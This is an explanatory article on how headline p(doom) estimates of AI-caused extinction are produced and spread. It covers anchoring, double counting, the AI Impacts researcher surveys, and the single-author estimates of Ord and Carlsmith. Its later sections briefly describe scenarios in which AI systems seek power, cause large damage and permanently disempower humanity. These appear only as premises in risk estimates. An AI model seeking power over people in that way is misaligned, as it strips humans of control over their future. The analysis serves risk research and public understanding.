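# How headline p(doom) figures circulate and influence later estimates

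## What p(doom) figures are and what anchoring on them would mean

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Such numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

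A headline p(doom) figure is a probability quoted widely without the method, question or range behind it. Most people who hear one never learn how it was estimated, and some later give a figure of their own. A few of these figures have circulated for years, and anyone who follows the subject closely enough to be asked for an estimate has probably already seen several.

A p(doom) is a degree of belief. Insurers can price the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, notes that no standard method for calculating p(doom) exists. Each figure expresses one person's view of how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose 10 to 20 percent is among the most quoted figures,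 told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Stating the guess as a percentage hides how rough it is from outsiders. Axios observes that inside a laboratory a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears the kind of risk that nobody would accept from an aircraft.

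Critics and defenders of p(doom) figures draw opposite conclusions from the guesswork behind them. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 and again in 2026, argues that probabilities carry no authority by themselves. People trust numbers more than verbal warnings because numbers usually come from a tested method, and the essay argues that no such method exists here. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also criticizes trading p(doom) numbers "a bit like baseball cards" and does not vouch for their accuracy. It nevertheless asks readers to treat the numbers as a sign that experts throughout the field are reporting an emergency. That argument relies on how many experts say so, so it is only as strong as their independence from one another.

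### One term, several questions

Two p(doom) estimates can be compared directly only if they are about the same event, and often they are not. Hubinger's 10 percent is for the death of every human by around 2036. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method for training language models on human feedback, gave 46 percent to humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within a decade of the arrival of AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete. That includes futures in which most people stay alive, and he gave only 20 percent to most humans dying in the same period. His ten years also start whenever such AI arrives, so his figure doesn't give a probability for any fixed date such as 2036. One person could therefore hold both estimates without contradiction, even though one is more than four times the other.

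Two people who agree about the yearly risk can report different p(doom) figures because they have different time spans in mind. Suppose both think the risk is a constant 1 percent a year. The one thinking of the next decade would report a p(doom) of about 10 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰), while the one thinking of the rest of the century, or about 75 years, would report about 53 percent (1 − 0.99⁷⁵). Sometimes the time span is left open, as when Emad Mostaque, founder of the company Stability AI, said in 2024 that his p(doom) was 50 percent "given an undefined time period".

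A p(doom) figure also depends on the conditions the speaker assumes. Some people estimate the chance of disaster assuming very capable AI gets built, while others factor in the chance that nobody builds it. For someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance it gets built, a 20 percent risk if it is built becomes 10 percent overall. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a conditional estimate in 2011 when he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the year after "something like human level AI". Estimates also depend on how the speaker expects people to respond to the danger. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* objects to any single p(doom) because two people can give the same high number for different reasons, one because she thinks the world cannot prevent catastrophe and the other because he thinks it can but won't.

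The table lists some of the most quoted figures, with the event and time span usually given for each. The statements by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and by Christiano are from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. Axios is the source for the figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and for the event attached to Hinton's figure. The December 2024 survey comes secondhand from *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a blog post by the commentator Hanania.

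| Who | Year | Number | Event | Time span, as quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 2020 | 1 in 6 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | Next 100 years |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 5% (median) | Human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Next 100 years |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future | Within 10 years of building powerful AI |
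| AI researchers, survey | 2024 | 10% (median) | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | None |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | None |
| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |

Ord's one in six covers existential catastrophe from all sources combined, including pandemics and nuclear war, so it is not strictly a p(doom) figure. Existential catastrophe here means human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The table includes the estimate because people quote it alongside the others.

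Six of the eight figures lie between 10 and 25 percent, counting Hubinger's lower bound as 10. Opinion as a whole varies far more. In the December 2024 survey that Hanania cites, a quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more. Scribner lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 percent and reports that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls doom far less likely than nuclear holocaust. Since there is no consensus, the recurrence of certain numbers needs an explanation.

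### Anchoring

One candidate is anchoring, in which a number already in mind pulls a later numerical judgment toward it more than the evidence behind the number warrants. The standard demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100, then asked about a percentage, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Subjects first said whether the wheel's number was higher or lower than the true share, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among subjects who started from 10 and 45 percent among those who started from 65, though the wheel's number had no bearing on the answer. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust from a starting value but stop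 too soon.

The wheel in the experiment was known to be random, so all of its influence was error, but a headline p(doom) figure may carry information. Someone who has thought about AI risk for an afternoon has good reason to move their estimate towards a leading researcher's when they learn it. Anchoring on a p(doom) would be any movement beyond what that information justifies.

Suppose a woman arrives at a p(doom) of 2 percent on her own. She then hears a well-known scientist say 10, and when an interviewer asks for her figure, she answers 7. If a fair judgment of the scientist's expertise would have taken her to 4, then two points of her movement are justified and three are anchoring. Nobody can tell from her answer how much of the movement was justified, and she may not know herself. Experimenters can avoid this problem in the laboratory by giving different people different numbers that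 they know are meaningless. Outside the laboratory, researchers can show fairly easily that people moved towards a published figure, but it is hard to show that they moved too far.

People in the field have worried about this effect for some time. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter objected to publishing only the lower bound of one's probability. The commenter granted that a lower bound is easier to defend and may be enough to justify action, but said that readers come away "anchored to the lowest number" in the range. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is such a lower bound. It is compatible with both 11 and 90 percent, but 10 is the only number it gives. The commenter was conjecturing about readers, however, and offered no measurements of the effect.

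### Why two people may give the same number

When two people both put p(doom) at 10 percent, for the same event and the same period, anchoring is one of four possible explanations. They may have reasoned separately, one from the difficulty of controlling systems cleverer than their makers and the other from the way companies behave in a race, and happened to reach the same figure. They may have relied on shared evidence, such as the same book and test results, without knowing each other's number, in which case an error in the book would mislead them both. One of them may have deliberately deferred to the other, raising her estimate from 3 percent to 10 after learning his because she takes his judgment as evidence. The fourth explanation is anchoring, in which she had 10 percent in her head from a news story when somebody asked for her estimate, and her answer stayed near it.

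These cases differ in how her answer would have changed under different circumstances. If she had never seen anyone else's number, she would still have reached 10 through separate reasoning or shared evidence, but not through deference or anchoring. If their agreement came from a book they had both read, and the book turned out to be wrong, we would expect both to revise their estimates. Someone who deferred can usually say so, because she knows whom she followed, but someone who was anchored may sincerely report that she worked the figure out herself. Real estimates are probably mixtures of all four.

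Many of these estimates first circulated in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The movement distinguishes between two kinds of estimate. An independent impression is the estimate a person would give from the arguments and evidence alone, before taking into account what others believe. An all-things-considered estimate is the one she gives after taking that into account. *Independent impression*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, traces the idea to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for each person's opinion "before they factored in the opinions of the others". Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, explains that an independent impression can take account of other people's reasons but not the mere fact that they hold a belief, so it could draw on Hinton's argument but not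 on his percentage. Hinton's own figure of 10 to 20 percent is an all-things-considered estimate, since he has said his personal view of the risk is above 50 percent.

A house price example shows how independent impressions and all-things-considered estimates get confused. Ruth has seen the house next door, and her independent impression is that it sold for £400,000. Omar, a retired estate agent who has also seen it, tells her he thinks £300,000. Ruth trusts him a little more than herself, so she gives his guess 60 percent of the weight and settles on an all-things-considered estimate of £340,000. Then Joan, who has never seen the house, asks them both and takes the midpoint of their answers, £320,000, believing she has given two opinions equal weight. But Omar's guess reached her both directly and through Ruth's estimate, so it carries 80 percent of the weight in her figure. Treating two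 estimates as separate evidence when one partly derives from the other is called double counting. If Ruth had reported her independent impression, Joan's midpoint would have been £350,000.

The error can grow. Seven more neighbours ask around, hear that everyone says about £320,000, and repeat it without looking at the house, since each thinks that so much agreement must be more reliable than his own glance. They need not be foolish to do this, but the street now has ten estimates based on only two people's inspection of the house. This is an information cascade, in which later people follow earlier public judgments and so add little information of their own.

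The accuracy lost to copying depends on how wrong a single guess tends to be. Suppose ten people each make a guess that is typically off by £50,000. If they guess separately and their errors are unrelated, the errors partly cancel, and the average is typically off by £50,000 divided by the square root of ten, or about £16,000. If nine of them copy the first, the average is still typically off by £50,000. Ten agreeing estimates are therefore strong evidence only when they are not copies. Estimates based on shared evidence fall somewhere in between, because people then make some of the same errors.

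Another drawback of copies is that they feel more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people predict a student's final average more confidently from a first-year record of all Bs than from one of As and Cs. Consistent information makes people more confident, and information is often most consistent when it is redundant, with one piece largely repeating another. Redundancy, they wrote, "decreases accuracy even as it increases confidence".

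Ruth's neighbours can at least check their estimates against the sale price one day. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasting is to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait, but Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that this is of little use when the forecast is the death of all humans. With no outcome to check the estimates against, readers have to rely more on agreement among experts, and to judge what that agreement is worth, they need to find out which numbers each expert had already heard.

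## How surveys of AI researchers produced medians of five and ten percent

The most quoted survey medians, 5 and 10 percent, come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents forecast when AI will reach various milestones and how good or bad the results will be for humanity. The 2023 wave had the most respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes its methods in detail.

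### From 21,800 names to 2,778 respondents

Grace and colleagues started with everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, five conferences and a journal, which gave them about 21,800 names. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 worked. Of the people they reached, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 percent.

To increase the number of responses, the survey team announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. In a pilot with about 2,000 researchers, they offered half of the group $50 and the other half nothing. The paid half replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. They estimated that the questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes. Good pay for a short task can draw in people with no particular interest in the subject, whom surveys of this kind tend to miss.

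The invitation was vague for a similar reason. It described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, because a survey openly about extinction would attract researchers who already worry about it. But the emails linked to earlier waves and included some of the organizers' names and affiliations, so a curious recipient could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk.

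To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave most questions to only a random fraction of respondents. It also randomly assigned different wordings of some questions to check whether the wording affected the answers, and sometimes the effect was large. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Another group estimated the same for every occupation, and its combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap of almost 70 years.

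### Four questions about catastrophe

AI Impacts asked respondents about the risk of catastrophe in two ways. Early in the survey, it asked everyone to imagine that "high-level machine intelligence" had arrived, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

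At the end of the survey, each respondent answered one of three versions of a more direct question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half were asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause this. About a quarter were asked the same question with the time limit "within the next 100 years". For the remaining quarter or so, the cause was instead "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

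| Question, 2023 | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Broad version: extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Control version: the same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Hundred-year version: the same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

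The mean for the "extremely bad" question was 9 percent. For the three versions of the extinction question, Grace and colleagues show the means as bars in a chart without printing the values.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, about 95 percent of the 2,778 respondents answered at least one of the three versions of the question on extinction or disempowerment, and 97 percent answered the one about "extremely bad" outcomes. Only 655 answered the hundred-year version, so that figure alone understates how many gave a view on extinction.

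A more serious problem is that none of the four questions was about extinction alone. AI Impacts chose the wider wording to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. It concedes that the answers don't show how much of the 5 percent is for extinction. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind, and AI Impacts warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

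### Why the narrower event got the higher median

Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Humans might also keep control of it and use it to destroy one another. The control version of the question covers only the first of these, so its probability cannot be higher than the broad version's, yet its median was twice as high.

Nobody answered both versions, so no respondent made this error. A person who gave 10 percent for loss of control might have given 15 percent for AI advances in general. But AI Impacts formed the groups at random from the same pool, so the groups' underlying views should differ only by chance. If the gap is too large or too regular to be chance, the wording must have caused it.

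Answers to the two versions differed less than their medians did. In the control version, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and in the broad version 47 percent did. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few answers lie between 5 and 10, and the median jumps from one to the other when the share giving 10 or more passes one half. If about 40 of the 1,321 people who got the broad version had answered 10 instead of 5, its median would also have been 10. With groups of these sizes, chance would produce a difference of 4 percentage points or more roughly one time in ten. Only the control version fits the slogan about "half of AI researchers", by one percentage point.

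In the hundred-year version, the median stayed at 5 percent even though the answers shifted lower, as they should when a deadline is added. The share giving at least 10 percent fell from 47 to 41 percent, a larger difference than the one between the broad and control versions and one that chance would rarely produce. Anyone comparing only the medians would conclude that naming loss of control doubled the estimated risk and that the deadline made no difference, even though the deadline had the larger effect on the share giving at least 10 percent.

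Chance still does not fully explain the higher median for loss of control. The 2022 medians were also 5 percent for the broad version and 10 percent for the control version, though only 149 and 162 people answered them, too few to settle the question. The wording could have raised the answers in at least two ways. Naming a cause may make the disaster easier to picture and therefore seem more likely. The control version is also ambiguous, and a hurried reader could assume that people cannot control AI and estimate only how likely that is to end in extinction, which would produce a higher number.

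The random split cannot explain the difference between the "extremely bad" question and the extinction versions, because the same people answered both. Only 38 percent of respondents put at least 10 percent on an "extremely bad" outcome, fewer than one might expect, since the question assumed that very powerful AI had already arrived and used extinction as its example of such an outcome. Some respondents may have classed disempowerment as only "on balance bad". Others may have given catastrophe a lower probability when dividing 100 percent among five outcomes than when estimating it alone.

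AI Impacts cautiously concludes from the four medians that the typical researcher should give at least a 5 percent chance to catastrophe from AI by any route at any time. The typical respondent already gives at least 5 percent to narrower outcomes, such as catastrophe within a century or through loss of control. The logic is sound, but the loss-of-control question alone would justify a minimum of 10 percent. Five percent is the safer choice because the median moves so easily between the two numbers.

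### The same answers as a median, a mean and a share

Grace and colleagues report enough about the answers to the "extremely bad" question to reconstruct their rough distribution. About 42 percent of respondents gave less than 5 percent, 20 percent gave at least 5 but less than 10, and 38 percent gave 10 or more. The median is 5 percent, which falls in the middle group. The mean is 9 percent because some respondents in the top group gave much larger numbers. If those below 5 averaged 1 percent, and everyone in the middle group answered exactly 5, then the top group must have averaged about 20.

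A few very high answers can pull the mean much further from the median. Imagine 100 researchers who answer the broad version as follows:

| Answer | Number of researchers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 40 |
| 5% | 13 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 30% | 12 |
| 60% | 15 |

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, the median is 5 percent and 47 people give at least 10 percent, as in the real survey. The mean is about 16 percent, and the 15 people who answered 60 percent contribute 9 of those 16 points. A journalist could truthfully report that the typical researcher in this group puts the risk at 5 percent, that the average estimate is 16 percent, or that almost half put it at 10 percent or more. These reports would give readers quite different impressions of how worried the group is.

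The share of respondents giving at least 10 percent often appears as a range. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, puts it between 37.8 and 51.4 percent. These are the lowest and highest shares from four different questions, not a margin of error around a single result. The 37.8 percent is for "extremely bad" outcomes and the 51.4 percent is for loss of control. The mean of 9 percent comes from the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, so it would be wrong to combine it with the 51.4 percent.

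### The medians over time

The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent in each of the first three waves.

| Wave | Respondents | "Extremely bad" | Broad version | Control version | Hundred-year version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 5% | 10% | – |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

Answers to the same question shifted between 2022 and 2023 even though the median held steady. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14 percent to 9, and the share of respondents giving at least 10 percent fell from 48 percent to 38. If a few more respondents had answered 10 percent in 2022, the median that year would have been 10, and the 2023 result would have looked like a sharp drop in concern. Two widely publicized open letters warned about AI during this period, so publicity does not seem to have pushed these estimates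 up.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, gives a median probability of 20 percent for an "extremely good" outcome. By 2022 that median had fallen to 10 percent, while the median for an "extremely bad" outcome had not changed.

Zhang and colleagues got a lower figure from a similar group in a 2019 survey, which Grace and colleagues mention. They offered the same five outcomes to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences from which AI Impacts drew its 2022 respondents. Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 took part, and their median for "extremely bad" was 2 percent. The steady 5 percent across AI Impacts' surveys is therefore a little less impressive than it looks, though the comparison doesn't show which survey came closer to what researchers as a whole believed.

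AI Impacts ran the 2024 wave in December of that year but did not publish the results until September 2026. Its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives no risk figures, so the available ones are secondhand. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, based on 1,489 answers. It also says that about a tenth of the people contacted took part. Hanania's figures for this wave show a wide spread of answers, which helps explain why the mean is so much higher than the median. As in 2023, a minority of high estimates pulled the mean up.

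It is too early to conclude that researchers' estimate of the risk doubled between 2023 and 2024, because SMARTmania does not specify whether the 10 percent comes from one version of the question or from several combined. If it comes from the control version, the median has not changed since 2022. If it comes from the broad version, a rise of about 3 percentage points in the share of respondents answering at least 10 percent would have been enough to produce it. Fewer people also took part in 2024, which makes it less certain who they were.

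### The 85 percent who did not reply

The most common objection to the survey is that researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to take it. The survey's response rate of 15 percent is not unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 percent and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10 percent. But we can't tell from a normal response rate whether the people who replied think like the people who didn't.

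Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued against the 2023 results and linked the survey to effective altruism. Critics say effective altruism's concern with speculative futures distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. Grace and colleagues list two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts denies that it had any reason to please them. It says that money for such work has been easy to find, and that it spent much of what it raised for the survey on paying respondents, in order to reduce bias.

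A fairly modest difference in willingness to reply could have produced the 5 percent median. Suppose that exactly half of the researchers AI Impacts contacted would have put at least 5 percent on an "extremely bad" outcome. If 17.5 percent of them replied, and only 12.5 percent of the others did, the overall response rate would be 15 percent and 58 percent of the answers would be 5 percent or higher, which are the figures AI Impacts obtained. With any larger difference, the true median would be below 5 percent. It would take a much larger difference to overturn the broader finding that many researchers put the risk at 5 percent or more. If the more worried researchers were twice as likely to reply, about 41 percent of everyone contacted would still give an answer in that range.

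Grace and colleagues could not learn the opinions of people who ignored their emails, so they compared public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and women and people working in industry were also underrepresented. These imbalances were sizeable, but most of the characteristics had little to do with how people answered. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59 percent gave 5 percent or more to an "extremely bad" outcome, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. Respondents who had spent 20 years or more in their field were less worried. In that group, 48 percent gave 5 percent or more, so the median was slightly below 5 percent.

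Uneven response rates across regions probably lowered the results. People in Asia were 84 percent as likely as average to respond. Respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median of 10 percent on the extinction questions, while those from North America and Europe gave 5 percent.

AI Impacts also considers whether unconcerned people quit after seeing the survey's topic. In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still be 5 percent even in a worst case where the least worried 5 percent left early and the least worried 5 percent of the remainder skipped the extinction question. This argument is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73 percent finished.

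About 15 percent of the people who opened the 2023 survey left before answering anything, but they could see no more than its first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. AI Impacts accepts that some researchers refuse to take part because they oppose this kind of research. In 2024 it asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Only twelve gave any, and two of them cited opposition of this kind.

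Researchers who work on preventing AI catastrophe probably replied more often, as AI Impacts acknowledges, but they cannot have been a large share of respondents. One would expect anyone working on the problem to say they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, and only 10.3 percent of respondents did.

AI Impacts' best evidence comes from people at the other end of that scale, who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject. The questionnaire illustrated "a little" with a topic that had come up in conversation a few times. Someone with so slight an interest is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey in order to register alarm about extinction. Yet their median across the extinction questions was also 5 percent. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9. Removing the most engaged respondents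 therefore does not lower the headline figure. (One table in the journal paper suggests a far wider divide, with 71 percent of the engaged group and 34 percent of the others giving more than 10 percent to "extremely bad" outcomes. The next table gives both groups a median of 5, which is impossible if 71 percent of one group answered above 10, so the wider divide is best left out of account.)

This makes it hard to argue that people deeply worried about AI risk produced the 5 percent median. Other biases are still possible. People who have thought little about AI risk may differ in how willing they are to answer questions about the future, and they may still have heard other people's estimates.

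## How the one-in-six estimate and other single-author figures were built

AI Impacts got its medians from the quick answers of many researchers. Most other headline figures each come from one person who thought about the problem for much longer. The best known is Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from any cause. Ord was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

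### The parts of the one in six

Ord also gave a separate estimate for each cause. Aird (2020) copied most of them into a database of published estimates of existential risk.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
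| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |

To get through the century, humanity has to avoid every one of these catastrophes. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is the product of the chances of avoiding each. For the four largest risks, that is 9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50, or about 82.4 percent, which leaves a 17.6 percent chance of catastrophe. Including the smaller risks raises the total to 17.9 percent, or 1 in 5.6, which Ord rounds to one in six.

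The risks are probably not independent. In the podcast interview Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord guessed that total risk would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower in a century in which climate change was not an issue. Since he puts the direct risk from climate change at only 0.1 points, the top of that range implies that most of its danger comes from making other catastrophes more likely, for instance by raising tensions between countries. But dependence between the risks can't change the total very much, because the total must lie between the largest single risk, 10 percent, and the sum of all the risks, 19 percent.

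AI accounts for more than half of the total. The other risks combine to about 9 percent, and more than half of that comes from two catch-all categories. "Other" human-made risks include dystopian regimes, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. "Unforeseen" risks are those nobody has thought of yet. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, was surprised that Ord rated these two categories 20 and 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

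One reader who commented on Aird's essay thought the estimates were too high. If unforeseen dangers had a 3 percent chance of killing everyone, the reader argued, we should often have seen smaller disasters of the same kind that killed a tenth of humanity, and we haven't. Others replied that most of the danger comes from technologies that don't exist yet, so they could not have caused smaller disasters. They added that some accidents, such as a physics experiment that ignites the atmosphere, would kill either everyone or no one. These replies explain why history can't rule out Ord's 1 in 30, but they give no reason to prefer it to 1 in 300.

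### How Ord reached one in ten for AI

Ord calls his method for AI very rough. He starts from what he takes to be the overall view of experts, that there is "something like a one in two chance" that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive within a century. To reach his estimate of one in ten, he must put the chance of catastrophe, if such agents arrive, at about one in five, and that figure is his own judgment.

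AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which Ord discusses in the book, probably influenced his one-in-two estimate. Researchers in the survey gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years and of automating all jobs within about 120, so Ord's century lies between their two forecasts. He also knew that their median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome once such machines exist was 5 percent. His comparable figure, one in five, is four times as high, so the survey's figure anchored his only weakly, if at all.

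It isn't clear which AI catastrophes Ord's one-in-ten estimate covers. Aird points out that Ord focuses on an AI system seizing control of the future but also mentions a gradual handover of power to AI and deliberate misuse by people. If he meant only the first, his estimate for AI as a whole should be higher than one in ten. Ord also assumes that humanity will recognize the danger and take significant steps against it. He thinks the total risk would be about twice as high if humanity carried on as usual.

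Ord warns that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI means anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent. The true total would be about 6 percent if every estimate were three times too high, and about 47 percent if every one were three times too low. One person made all the estimates, so it is quite possible that the errors all run in the same direction. Aird thought even a factor of three was surprisingly confident for this subject. A commenter suggested that the factor of three reflects rounding to the nearest power of ten, which can put a number off by a factor of at most about 3.2. That would explain the 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, but not 1 in 30 or 1 in 50, which are not powers of ten.

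Ord argues that large disagreements about the risk matter less than they seem to. Someone who puts the AI risk at 1 in 100 would need only moderately strong evidence to move to 1 in 10 (evidence about 11 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't), and at either level the risk would be a global priority. The headline figure is more sensitive to the AI estimate than this policy conclusion is. With AI at 1 in 100, the total would be about one in ten instead of one in six.

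Ord returned to the subject in *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after the book, because the question people ask him most is how the risks have changed. The one-in-six figure people quote is still his 2020 estimate.

### An earlier estimate from the same institute

A survey from Ord's institute had produced a similar total twelve years earlier. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, asking them to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median for human extinction from any cause was 19 percent. People who attend such a conference presumably already take the subject seriously, so they are a poor guide to what scientists in general believed. Sandberg and Bostrom also excluded blank answers, though some people may have left a question blank because they thought the risk was zero.

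| Risk | 2008 survey: extinction by 2100 (median) | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 19% | About 17% |
| AI | 5% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | About 3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | Part of "other", 2% |

The totals are close, but Ord's covers more outcomes and a later date, so the conference participants were more pessimistic. The individual risks differ much more. Ord's estimate is double theirs for AI and a tenth of theirs for nuclear war, so he can't have simply copied the survey. He could still have found a total near 20 percent natural because people around him had been giving such numbers for years. In 2002, according to Aird's database, Bostrom put the chance of an existential disaster at probably 25 percent or more.

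Aird noticed the similarity in 2020 and saw that it might be either a reason to trust both totals or a sign of anchoring or an information cascade. He warned in the database that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers and talked at length. But people in the same circle did not always agree. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, put the risk for this century at 1 percent around the time Ord's book came out. In a response to Ord, James Fodor gave 0.05 percent for unaligned AI, 200 times less than Ord, though he warned readers not to take his own numbers very seriously.

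Some of the estimates in Aird's database are much more casual than Ord's. When Paul Christiano said in 2019 that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, he added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number". Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Ord's, said in an interview that humanity had a two-thirds chance of surviving AI, then lowered the figure to 50 percent, explaining that it "fluctuates a lot".

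### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, showed more of his reasoning. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or strategy.

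| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
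| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number, but they don't determine its exact value. He assigns the third premise a probability of only 40 percent because he expects testing to expose many dangerous systems and fear of liability to deter companies from using them. For the fifth premise, he notes that a trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humanity losing control of its future.

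He would add a percentage point or two to the 5 percent for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and he says his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Moderate changes to two premises are enough to double the original figure. For example, raising the third from 40 to 60 percent and the fifth from 40 to 55 would bring the product to 10.6 percent.

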